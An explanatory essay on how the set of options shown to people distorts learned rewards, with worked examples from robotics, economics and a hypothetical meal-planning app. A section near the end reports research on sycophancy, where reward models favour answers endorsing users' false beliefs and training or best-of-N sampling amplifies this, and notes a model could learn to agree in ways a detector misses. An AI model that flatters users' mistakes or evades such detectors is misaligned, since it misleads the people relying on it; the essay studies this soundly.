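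Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so difficult that even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have carried the cup in any way, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

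Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot with too large a list of options can become certain of the wrong reward. If the list is too small, the worst case is that the robot learns nothing, because the list contains only the demonstration itself. They also prove that too large a list makes the robot overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues mostly found underconfidence.

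If a system assumes that people choose perfectly rationally, adding an option to the set can only rule out reward functions. Under a Boltzmann model, an extra option can also weaken the evidence for the leading reward function. Suppose an app is learning whether a household prefers spicy or mild food, and it starts with even odds. It assumes that the household gets a reward of 2 from the kind of dish it prefers and 0 from the other kind. When the household picks a spicy curry over a mild stew, the app assigns an 88% probability to a preference for spice. If the app wrongly assumes that a spicy chilli was also available, that probability is only 81%, because a household that likes spice would have been just as likely to pick the chilli.

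Jonnavittula and Losey build their list of options from the demonstrations. They add versions of each demonstration with small random deviations, fewer joystick commands, or steadier commands. The person could probably have done these things too, and many of them spill more coffee than the demonstration did, so the robot can infer that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Waiting for people to demonstrate their own limits would take too long. In one calculation, a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and clearly prefers tilting. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen a flip is at most 29%.

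In a test of the method, ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. The method estimated the true reward more accurately, and with lower regret, than either a method that assumed the students could demonstrate anything or one that added only random deviations. But the tasks were designed to prevent the students from demonstrating what they wanted, which favours a method that assumes limited ability. The method might misread a skilled user who tilted the cup on purpose.

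The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the list's contents matter more than its size. In both the coffee and bean examples, the inference goes wrong when the list includes better options that the person didn't have, and the error is worst when the list also omits the worse options that they did have.

### Near-copies on the list

Even a list of options that the person really had can distort the model's predictions if some are almost the same. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If a planner adds two more routes on the right that barely differ from the first, the model gives each of the four a probability of 0.25. This halves the predicted chance of going left, although the person faces much the same decision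 as before.

This is especially awkward for robots, because an arm can move in infinitely many slightly different ways. The number of near-copies on the list then depends on how the planner happened to sample them. Here the near-copies affect how the system interprets one person's choice, whereas the near-duplicates discussed earlier distorted the pooling of many people's choices.

LESS, which stands for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections, divides each option's weight by the number of similar options, counting partly similar ones as fractions:

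$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')},\qquad s(\xi,\xi')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(\xi)-\phi(\xi')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of its features, such as its distance from an obstacle, and $\sigma$ determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. If the three routes on the right are practically identical, each gets a third of its former weight, and the left route's probability returns to 0.5. If each pair on the right has a similarity of 0.5, each route's weight is halved, and the left route's probability is 0.4. In the chilli example, treating chilli and curry as the same dish restores the app's confidence to 88%.

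Bobu and colleagues tested whether people really choose this way. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two extra routes on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5%.

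The result differed from the Boltzmann prediction by a statistically significant amount, but not from the LESS prediction. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points. The study is good evidence that the Boltzmann model exaggerates the effect of near-copies, but it leaves open whether near-copies have a smaller effect or none.

Bobu and colleagues then simulated demonstrations with each model and used each model to infer the reward from them. They used eight reward functions and 150 random seeds, for 1,200 sets of demonstrations per model. Inference was more accurate when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations, but this doesn't show which model fits people. The simulation also helped explain the errors. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many others on the list, and too much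 from an unusual one.

The last experiment is the most relevant to systems that generate their own lists. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, they kept it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. For every demonstration, the learner inferred the person's preferences ten times, each time with a different random sample of alternative trajectories. In the laptop task, LESS produced more consistent inferences than the Boltzmann model when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, but in the body task the models differed significantly only at 1,000.

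When the learner combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed and the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few unusual demonstrations dominated its answer every time. Such an answer could be consistently wrong, and the experiment measured only consistency because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. A team that samples its own list is safest using a large sample and checking that a fresh one gives the same answer.

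### Options that people saw but didn't notice

Even a complete record of the screen can overstate the choice set, as the peanuts show. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a milder version of the problem, in which people see both options but pay limited attention to the difference between them. The log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would find on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as picking whatever comes first. A 50–50 split can mean that two options are equally good, or that an important difference is hard to see.

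If attention varies between pairs, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when most choices in every pair favour the better option. Suppose a household would, on reflection, prefer dinner A to B and B to C. A's advantage appears only in the small print, so A beats B just 53% of the time and C just 55%. C looks unappetising next to B, so B beats C 73% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows average win rates, which are 60% for B and 54% for A, so the learner ranks B first.

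Xing also proves that choices alone can't in general separate reward, attention and default tendencies. Extra measurements can help. In data from a perceptual task, response times contained information, missing from the individual choices, about the size of the difference. Gaze behaved like an additional default tendency, pulling choices towards one option.

### Assuming only a minimum number of options

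Economists who study purchases have the same problem. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) assume only that everyone considered at least some minimum number of options, $\kappa$, and chose the best of them, so they don't have to specify which options each person considered. They also allow the options people consider to depend on their preferences in any way.

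Suppose an app offers five dinners, and every household considers at least three. A household can miss at most two dinners, so the one it picks must be among its top three. If 60% of households pick lasagne, then lasagne must be in the top three for at least 60% of them. In general, with $n$ options and any group of options $K$,

$$P(\text{choice is in }K)\le P(\text{one of the top }n-\kappa+1\text{ options is in }K)$$

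Barseghyan and colleagues keep every distribution of preferences that satisfies all these inequalities, so they usually get a range instead of a single estimate. If $\kappa$ equals $n$, everyone considered every option, as in the standard model. If $\kappa$ is 1, people may have considered only the option they chose, so we can't learn anything from the data about what they want.

They applied the method to 111,890 American households that bought car insurance. Each household chose a deductible, the amount it would pay itself after a collision, from $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. If each household considered at least three of these options, the average household would pay between $62 and $307 above the expected loss to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

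More specific assumptions gave much narrower estimates. If households considered random subsets of the deductibles, the average was $115 to $117. If each deductible had its own fixed chance of being considered, it was $211 to $216. The two intervals are almost $100 apart, though each is no more than $5 wide. An interval's width reflects only the uncertainty that remains if its assumption about choice sets is correct.

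The data also contain evidence that many households didn't consider all five deductibles. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 added as much to the premium as lowering it from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay that much for a $50 reduction should be even more willing to pay it again for a $100 reduction. The $200 deductible is therefore almost never the best of the five, yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Assuming also that the number of options a household considers doesn't depend on its risk aversion, Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that at least 76% of households considered only some of the options.

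That figure relies on a particular model of how people value risk, and on people choosing the best option they considered, but some households may have made a mistake. When Barseghyan and colleagues added random errors to the model, small ones barely changed the range of average risk aversion. With errors half as large as the typical price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

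### What a team can do

The easiest remedy is to record every option shown, its position on the screen and whether it was available, because a learner can't reconstruct this from the choices. Barseghyan and colleagues' review includes studies that used periodic stock counts from vending machines and web browsing records to identify which options people had.

The log also needs to record what any button like "something else" stood for. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, study options whose contents are unknown and vary between people. Suppose a household gives curry a reward of 2 and stew 1. The app offers curry on Fridays, when "something else" means a takeaway worth 2, and stew on Mondays, when it means leftovers worth 0. The household picks curry on 50% of Fridays and stew on 73% of Mondays. A learner that treats "something else" as a single fixed option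 will wrongly rank stew above curry. Liao and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations. They prove that such grouping is safe if either the hidden options are next to each other in everyone's ranking or the mix of hidden options doesn't change with the menu.

A log can't show what people noticed or could have cooked, so the next option is to **ask what they considered**. After a small random sample of choices, the app could ask which of the other dinners had been possible that evening. It is better to ask soon after the choice, because people may misremember, and not too often, because the question may make them look at later menus more carefully. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could also check with the person when a choice seems implausible given the listed options.

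If asking is impractical, the team can **infer which options the person considered**. Jonnavittula and Losey's method does this for demonstrations. Economists often look for something that affects what people notice but not what they want, such as advertising in a study of computer purchases. An app can create such a variable by randomising the order of its suggestions. If people choose a dish much more often when it is at the top of the screen than at the bottom, they are probably overlooking it lower down or defaulting to whatever comes first. This approach still needs a model of how attention works, which may be wrong.

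When none of these establishes which options the person had, the team should **report the range**. It can fit the reward under several plausible choice sets and rely only on the conclusions they share. In the first example, the probability that curry is the favourite was either 76% or less than 0.1%, depending on whether the household had rice, so the app shouldn't act on either figure. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the next piece of feedback by how much it would reduce the worst-case error, whatever the answer. Here the app could offer curry and lasagne on a few evenings when it knows the household has rice.

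## Checking whether people or the generator change during collection

Every method so far assumes that the household's tastes and the language model's suggestions stay the same while the app collects choices. But six months of mild dinners could change what the household considers spicy, and if the company retrains the language model on the household's taps, the model will start suggesting different dinners. Either change can shift the learned reward. A learner that fits the data badly can also shift it, even when tastes and suggestions stay the same.

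### Judging an amount by the company it keeps

In range-frequency theory, which Parducci proposed in 1965, how large a value seems depends on where it falls between the smallest and largest values a person has recently seen and on how many of those values it exceeds.

Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, tested a stricter theory called decision by sampling, in which only rank matters. Under this theory, people compare an amount with others that come to mind, and its subjective value is the fraction of those amounts that it exceeds. Ten dollars exceeds three of the four amounts $2, $5, $8 and $15, but only one of $2, $15, $19 and $25.

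In the first experiment, 41 psychology students chose between pairs of gambles, such as a 60% chance of £200 or a certain £10. The chances of winning were the same for everyone (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%), but the prizes differed between two randomly assigned groups. One group saw mostly small prizes (£10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500), and the other saw mostly large ones (£10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500). Each student made 150 choices, plus 30 in which one gamble was plainly better, to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention.

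The two sets have the same range, so the experiment isolates the effect of frequency. £200 is larger than four of the other five prizes in the first set, while £310 is larger than only one in the second. Decision by sampling therefore predicts that £200 will seem more valuable to the first group than £310 does to the second.

Stewart and colleagues estimated each prize's utility by fitting a model of choice between a safer gamble, with chance $q$ of winning $y$, and a riskier one, with chance $p$ of winning a larger prize $x$:

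$$\log\frac{P(\text{safer})}{P(\text{riskier})}=b+\gamma\log\frac{q\,u(y)}{p\,u(x)}$$

Here $u$ is utility, $\gamma$ is how consistently people choose, and $b$ is a general leaning towards safe gambles. With the utility of £500 set to 1 in both groups, the fitted utility of £200 in the first group was indeed higher than that of £310 in the second ($p=0.008$). The first group's utility function rose steeply and then flattened, which economists usually interpret as a dislike of risk. The second group's function rose slowly and then steepened.

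The result held up in several variations. In one, 56 students saw either the mostly small prizes or evenly spaced ones. Both sets included £100 and £200, and both amounts had higher fitted utilities in the mostly small set. An online version with hypothetical prizes gave a similar result. Changing the distribution of probabilities or delays also changed the functions fitted to them. Stewart and colleagues concluded that the shape of a utility function depends at least partly on the questions asked, and that this effect was about as large as the differences between individuals.

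If a skewed menu of candidate goals changed people's preferences, collecting more choices or using a more flexible learner would not correct the bias.

### The same effect without a change in people

Stewart and six other economists and psychologists later re-examined the result in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019). They reanalysed five of the original experiments and added 14 new ones, for a total of 1,880 participants. The effect replicated in seven of the eight new experiments that were close variations on the originals.

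The other six tested the explanation. In four of them, with 233 participants in total, each person made choices from both sets of amounts or probabilities, mixed together, with nothing to indicate which set a choice came from. If decision by sampling were right, fitting the choices from each set separately should give the same function, because everyone had seen the same mixture. The two functions still differed in the usual direction.

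A change in people seems unlikely to have caused this, since the same person supplied both halves at the same time. Alempaki and colleagues compared the choices directly, without fitting a model, and found no sign of the effect. When they simulated choices and tried to recover the utilities, they found that a slightly wrong model could produce such differences by itself.

The straight-line learner from the first section had a similar problem. But Stewart and colleagues fitted a separate utility to each amount, so a restriction on the shape of the utility function can't be the cause here, though the rule that turns utilities into choices can still be wrong.

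Suppose a household's rewards are 6 for curry, 2 for stew and 0 for soup, and it follows the Bradley–Terry model except that it taps the wrong dinner one time in ten. When the app offers only stew and soup, the household taps stew 80% of the time, and the fitted advantage of stew over soup is 1.42. Suppose instead that 45% of menus pair curry with stew, 45% pair curry with soup, and only 10% pair stew with soup. The household still taps stew over soup 80% of the time, but the fitted advantage falls to 0.74, which predicts 68%. Accidental taps make curry look much less popular than it is, and they make it win almost equally often against stew and soup. Because most of the data now consists of those wins, the fitted rewards for stew and soup are closer together than the true ones.

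The direct comparison shows that no part of the original effect has to come from people, so the original evidence no longer supports the claim that skewed questions change what people want. Alempaki and colleagues write only that misspecification "may plausibly explain" the effect, and simulations showing that it could produce the pattern don't prove that it explains every instance.

### Asking everyone the same questions

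A more direct test is to give two groups differently skewed menus, then ask both the same questions, called *anchor questions*, and compare their raw answers before fitting a reward.

Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025) ran an experiment of this kind for *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*. Participants first made a series of choices that involved mostly small or mostly large rewards. They then moved on to choices that were identical for everyone, without being told of the change, and also rated how strongly they preferred the option they picked. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They excluded people whose reported experience on the recruitment site didn't match their account, which left 728 of 1,020 valid participants.

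Forsgren and colleagues report strong evidence that the earlier skew didn't have the predicted effect on which options people picked or on how strongly they preferred them. Some people saw the choices described as gambles and others saw them described as jobs on the site, with the same rewards and the same chances of being paid. The evidence that this changed their answers was extremely strong. So rewriting the text around the menus halfway through collection may be a bigger concern than skew in the menus.

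The experiment covers choices between two risky options, so it doesn't settle the matter for every kind of judgement. Forsgren and colleagues call for independent replications. They also review one experiment that varied frequency but not range and still got results consistent with decision by sampling. Range may matter more when people name a price. Stewart and colleagues cite an auction study in which doubling the range of possible prices doubled what people would pay to avoid a series of electric shocks.

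For the meal-planning app, the company could randomly assign new households to mostly mild or mostly hot menus for a month, then show both groups the same ten pairs of dinners, with the same photos, wording and screen positions. People should be fairly evenly split on each pair, because choices are unlikely to shift much on a pair that everyone already agrees on. Choices are better than ratings for this comparison, since a household that rates a curry 8 out of 10 for heat after a month of mild food may just be using the scale differently.

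The company can then fit the learner separately to each group's ordinary menus, leaving out the anchors, and see what each fit predicts for the anchors.

| Raw answers to the anchors | Predictions for the anchors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Same | No sign of a problem |
| Same in both groups | Different | The estimate depends on the menu |
| Different | Same or different | People responded to the menu |

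Noise could also produce the pattern in the second row if the fits are imprecise, so the company needs to calculate how much the fits would differ by chance. The pattern in the last row may combine a real change in people with estimation error.

"Same" needs a definition too, because a small test will usually find no significant difference. With one answer per household to a given anchor, about 300 households per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share giving a particular answer. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 per group. Asking the same 300 households four times gives less information than asking 1,200 households once, because one household's answers tend to resemble each other. It is best to decide in advance how large a change would matter, and then check whether the margin of error rules it out.

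If a household saw mild and hot menus in random order, a company that has already collected its data can fit the choices from each kind of menu separately. The household had the same recent experience in both cases, so a clear difference in what the two fits imply for the same dinners suggests that the learner is the cause.

### Training changes the next set of candidates

When the loop repeats, the generator's behaviour depends on what the learner inferred in the previous round. Shapira and colleagues analyse how one such round of training affects sycophancy, in which a language model endorses a user's false belief. Their mathematics applies to any behaviour, including suggesting mild dinners.

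They assume the same kind of penalised training as in the analysis of greedy sampling, and call the model's behaviour before training the base policy. In the best possible result, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

Let $g$ be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, so the average of $g$ is the behaviour's share of all answers. Training then changes that share by

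$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than the others. It is calculated under the base policy because training reweights the answers that the model already gives, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

Suppose 20% of answers are of one type, and each has a reward 1 higher than every other answer. With $\beta=1$, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × ($e$ − 1), or 0.275, and the denominator is 1.344. That type's share rises by about 20 percentage points, to 40%.

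This calculation is easier with odds. Training multiplies the odds by $e$, from 1:4 to about 2.7:4. Suppose the new model supplies the next round's candidates, the advantage stays at 1, and the next penalty applies to departures from the new model. Then the next round of training multiplies the odds by $e$ again, and the share reaches 65%.

| Rounds of training | Share if each round builds on the last | Share if each round restarts from the original | Random pairs with one answer of each type, if building on the last |
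|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| 2 | 65% | 40% | 46% |
| 3 | 83% | 40% | 28% |
| 4 | 93% | 40% | 13% |

The share grows because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. Two such rounds at strength 1 have the same effect as one round at strength 2, so a team can apply what looks like a moderate penalty every time and still end up far from the original model. If the team instead retrained from the original model each time with the same reward, the share would stay at 40%.

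The last column shows a coverage problem. By the fourth round, only 13% of random pairs let people choose between the two types. If the advantage was a mistake, people have fewer chances to correct it with each round.

A rare behaviour grows slowly at first. The same advantage takes a behaviour that starts at 1% to only 2.7% after one round, but to 60% after five. A team would need to label about 1,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first-round increase.

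Shapira and colleagues show that the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common when training is weak enough, but that strong training gives more influence to a few answers with very high rewards. Suppose all the correcting answers have a reward of 0, while 90% of the endorsing answers have a reward of −1 and the other 10% have a reward of 4, so the endorsing answers average −0.5. If endorsing answers start at 20% of the total, training at $\beta=0.1$ lowers their share slightly, to 19.4%, but training at $\beta=1$ raises it to 59%, even though a check on average rewards would have predicted a fall.

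### When the reward changes along with the generator

The table holds the advantage at 1, but if people disagree, each new mix of candidates can produce a different ranking.

In the Paris example, romance ranked first when the three topics were equally common. Suppose training then raises romance to 70% of the descriptions and leaves art and food with 15% each. Most raters prefer food to romance, so food now has an average win rate of 54%, compared with 51.5% for romance and 39% for art. The next reward model ranks food first, so training starts to promote food.

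Nobody's opinion has changed. Someone who looked only at the sequence of reward models might conclude that people had grown tired of romance.

### Sycophancy in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, while in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128.

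For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, these reward models gave answers endorsing the user's mistake a higher average score than answers correcting it. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user made a suggestion. On those prompts, a system that follows the reward models would have an incentive to agree with the mistake.

The next experiment used best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes behaviour without any training. Even small differences in reward can have a large effect, because only the order of the scores matters. If 20% of a model's answers endorse a mistake, and each of them scores even slightly higher than every answer that corrects it, the best of four answers endorses the mistake 59% of the time and the best of 16 endorses it 97% of the time.

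Shapira and colleagues used answers from a different model to divide the prompts by whether the endorsing or the correcting answers had scored higher. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the theory predicts. They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the corresponding model without that training.

The reward models and the language models' answers are real, but the users and their false beliefs are constructed. The experiments don't follow a model through several rounds in which it supplies its own candidates, so the growth from 20% to 93% is calculated rather than observed. The comparison with the trained model is the closest to ordinary practice, though reinforcement learning can change a model in many ways at once.

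Explanations of the raters' bias are still conjecture. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that shares it. If they are right, a reward model could become more sycophantic when a team switches from independent raters to feedback from users, even if no individual changes their mind.

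### A penalty that prevents the increase

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the base model's endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average among the others. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

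In the example with a constant advantage of 1, the penalty is 1 and the share stays at 20%. In the example with a few very high rewards, the penalty is about 1.76 at $\beta=1$, even though the endorsing answers have a lower average reward. Among all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the policy trained with the penalty is closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one training would have produced without it. This is meant to preserve the other effects of training as much as possible.

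Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that prevents an increase on average.

Both versions need a program that detects whether an answer endorses the user's belief, and the penalty should apply only when the belief is false. Endorsement is hard to detect when an answer agrees through emphasis or omission. Training against an imperfect detector may also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling.

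The penalty keeps a behaviour at its starting level but doesn't remove it, so in a repeated loop the starting level should be the original model's. If an imperfect detector lets the behaviour's share rise by two points each round, ten rounds will add 20 points, but a team that compares each round only with the previous one will see a rise of just two points each time.

### A recommender that counts its own suggestions

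A loop can also form without retraining a language model. Suppose the app has two dinners, curry and stew, and the household likes them equally. Each evening the app suggests one, and the household accepts it half the time. The app suggests each dinner with probability proportional to its past taps, and both dinners start with a count of one.

If curry happens to get more taps early on, the app shows it more often, which gives it more chances to collect taps. Probability theorists call this process a Pólya urn. The share of evenings on which the app suggests curry eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. One household in five ends up with an app that suggests the same dinner more than 90% of the time. The tap counts would keep growing and look like strong evidence of a preference.

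Dividing the taps on each dinner by the number of times the app suggested it solves the problem here, since both rates approach 50%. Dividing by how often a language model proposes a goal is the same kind of correction. A learner that models the household's choice among the options on the screen also avoids this error, as long as that model is right. Neither correction helps much with a dinner that the app has almost stopped suggesting. For that, the app needs to suggest dinners at random on a small share of evenings, perhaps one in twenty, and record which evenings those were.

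This household is deliberately simple. Real people might get bored with curry, which would slow the loop, or come to like it through familiarity, which would speed it up. Taps alone don't show whether a household has learned to love curry or rarely sees anything else.

### Keeping a group on the original menus

To separate changes in people from changes in the generator, the company can keep a small, randomly chosen group of households on the original language model and give the other households each new version. Both groups answer the same anchor questions every month.

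Suppose 20% of menus initially offer a spicy dinner against a mild one, the rest offer only mild food, and households pick the spicy dinner 60% of the time when it is offered. Spicy dinners then get 12% of all taps. Six months later, half the menus offer that choice, and spicy dinners get 30% of taps. If households still pick spicy food in 60% of the anchor questions, the change in menus accounts for the whole increase.

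If the anchor answers have changed by the same amount in both groups, the cause is probably something outside the app, such as the weather. If they have changed only among households with the new menus, the menus have probably changed what people choose. The company should include households that stopped using the app if it can still reach them, because people who dislike spicy food may be the first to leave as the menus get spicier.

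The company needs separate anchors for the generator. After every update, it can give the new model the same few hundred requests, label the dinners it suggests, and compare the share of each label with the original model's. It should also store the model version with every menu. Without that record, it can't tell later whether a change in the household's taps came from the household or from a software update.

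## Measuring how much the result depends on the generator

A company that stores every menu, choice and model version can measure how much its learned reward depends on the language model that suggested the dinners. It picks a reference distribution, reweights its stored choices, inserts near-duplicates, and tests the reward on dinners from a different generator. Only the last step needs new choices from households.

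### Choosing the reference distribution

Suppose a learned reward predicts 95% of choices between mild dinners but only 60% of choices between spicy ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% if nine in ten test comparisons are mild, 77.5% if half are, and 63.5% if one in ten is. A measure of distortion also depends on the mix of comparisons, so it can't be interpreted unless the team states the mix. The team should choose the mix before seeing any results, because afterwards it could pick the one that makes the reward look best.

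Using the mix that households will see after launch as the reference weights each error by how many people it affects. The company usually cares about this, but it has to forecast the mix, which the app will help to create. This reference also gives almost no weight to rare but serious errors, so a mistake about nut allergies that affects one menu in a thousand would barely change the figure.

Giving every kind of dinner equal weight protects the rare kinds and prevents a generator from tilting the result by paraphrasing one idea many times. But someone has to decide what counts as a kind. In the Paris example, counting food and restaurants as two topics instead of one changed the winner.

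A third reference is the output of the current policy, which is the system's present way of choosing what to output. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that during RLHF the reward model scores only outputs from the policy being trained, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other systems' outputs can be misleading. The current policy's output is the best reference for predicting the effect of the next round of training, but it goes out of date as soon as that round ends, and it gives zero weight to anything the policy never produces.

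If a team can't settle on one reference, it is better to report a figure for each than to average them.

### Reweighting the same choices

The team can now ask what it would have learned from the same people with a different mix. If the generator drew both candidates in each pair independently, each comparison between $y$ and $z$ gets the weight

$$w_{yz}=\frac{t(y)\,t(z)}{q(y)\,q(z)}$$

where $q$ is a candidate's share of the mix that the generator used and $t$ is its share of the target mix. If the generator chose the two candidates together, the team should use the shares of each type of pair instead. It then refits the reward with these weights and repeats the process for several target mixes.

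Reweighting costs precision. The usual approximation for what is left is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

As an illustration, suppose the app has 1,000 comparisons, 900 of type A and 100 of type B, and the team wants the two types to count equally. Each comparison of type B then needs nine times the weight of one of type A:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(900\times 1+100\times 9)^2}{900\times 1^2+100\times 9^2}=\frac{3{,}240{,}000}{9{,}000}=360$$

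The reweighted data carry about as much information as 360 comparisons collected from an even mix, so the standard errors are about 1.7 times as large as they would be with 1,000 comparisons from that mix. Reweighting to give type B a 90% share would reduce the equivalent number to about 120. The formula assumes that all the comparisons are about equally noisy, and it describes the fit as a whole. A conclusion about type B alone still rests on 100 comparisons.

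The Paris raters show what the results can look like. Suppose the team has 1,000 comparisons from a generator that made the three topics equally common, and reweights them so that food's share varies while romance and art split the rest equally. The average win rates, which determine the fitted ranking, are:

| Food's share | Romance | Art | Food | Ranking | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
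| 10% | 58.0% | 43.0% | 45.5% | Romance, food, art | 645 |
| 30% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 46.5% | Romance, art, food | 990 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 47.5% | Art, romance, food | 790 |
| 70% | 46.0% | 61.0% | 48.5% | Art, food, romance | 388 |

These win rates form three straight lines when plotted against food's share. The lines cross at 20%, 40% and 60%, so the same choices support four different rankings. The reference distribution determines which crossings matter. If food will make up between 25% and 35% of what people see, romance wins throughout that range and the team can mostly ignore the other rankings. If the plausible range includes 40%, the data don't determine a winner.

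The plot needs error bars, especially at the ends, where a few comparisons have most of the weight. The team can get them by resampling whole households with replacement and refitting each time. Resampling individual choices would make the bars too narrow.

Flat lines are good news, but only about the kinds of dinner already in the data.

### Adding near-duplicates

The next test measures how easily a few paraphrases could change the result. The team copies all the dinners of one kind, gives the copies the same win rates as the originals, and refits. It then removes the copies and does the same for the next kind.

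Adding exact copies is another way of reweighting, but it answers a more concrete question. In the Paris example, an extra copy of food puts art first, just as adding restaurants did. An extra copy of romance keeps romance first but moves food ahead of art, and an extra copy of art does not change the ranking. A team that duplicated only art would have concluded that the ranking was stable, so it needs to try every kind.

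Copies add no information about what people want. If the software treats them as new data, its standard errors will be too small, so the team should calculate standard errors from the original comparisons. The team can also rerun the test with the weighted estimator described earlier, which should give nearly the same rewards with and without the copies.

Real paraphrases make a harder test because a neural reward model may score two wordings of the same dinner differently, and people may prefer the shorter wording. Checking the model's scores for a hundred paraphrased pairs takes very little work, but finding out whether people treat the wordings alike requires collecting new choices from them.

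### Trying a second generator

The reweighting and duplication tests use only dinners the first generator suggested. The team can also have a second generator suggest dinners, collect people's choices among them, and check how well the learned reward predicts those choices.

One generator's pairs may be harder to predict than another's. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and two dinners' rewards differ by 1, even the true reward predicts only 73% of choices between them. If the rewards differ by 3, it predicts 95%. So if a learned reward is less accurate on a second generator's pairs, that may just be because the dinners in each pair are closer in quality. Researchers can account for this by training a reward on each generator's comparisons and testing both rewards on both sets.

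Razin and colleagues have results of this kind. They trained reward models on blends of answers sampled from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they were about to train, and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the better answer in each pair in place of human raters.

| Source of the training comparisons | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
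|---|---|---|
| All from Pythia | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Three-quarters from Pythia | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| All from UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Within each column, the reward models are evaluated on the same test. Training on the other source's data lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points on Pythia's answers and 13 on UltraFeedback's. A team that tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the reward model that was worst on the answers it was going to score during training. Blending in a quarter of UltraFeedback data barely lowered accuracy on Pythia's answers and raised it by 10 points on UltraFeedback's. A program supplied the labels, so the gaps may not be the same size for human choices.

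The second generator has to differ from the first in which goals it tends to leave out. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards similar values, so replacing one language model with another could leave the same gap in both datasets. For the app, dinners from old cookbooks or from the households themselves would be a better test than dinners from another language model.

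### Rank correlation, accuracy and regret

Each test produces two or more fitted rewards, and the team has to say how far apart they are. Spearman's rank correlation compares their rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between option $i$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ options without ties,

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. A swap at the top lowers the score by as much as the same swap at the bottom. If the first and second of ten dinners trade places, the score is still 0.988, but an app that orders the favourite would now order a different dinner every time.

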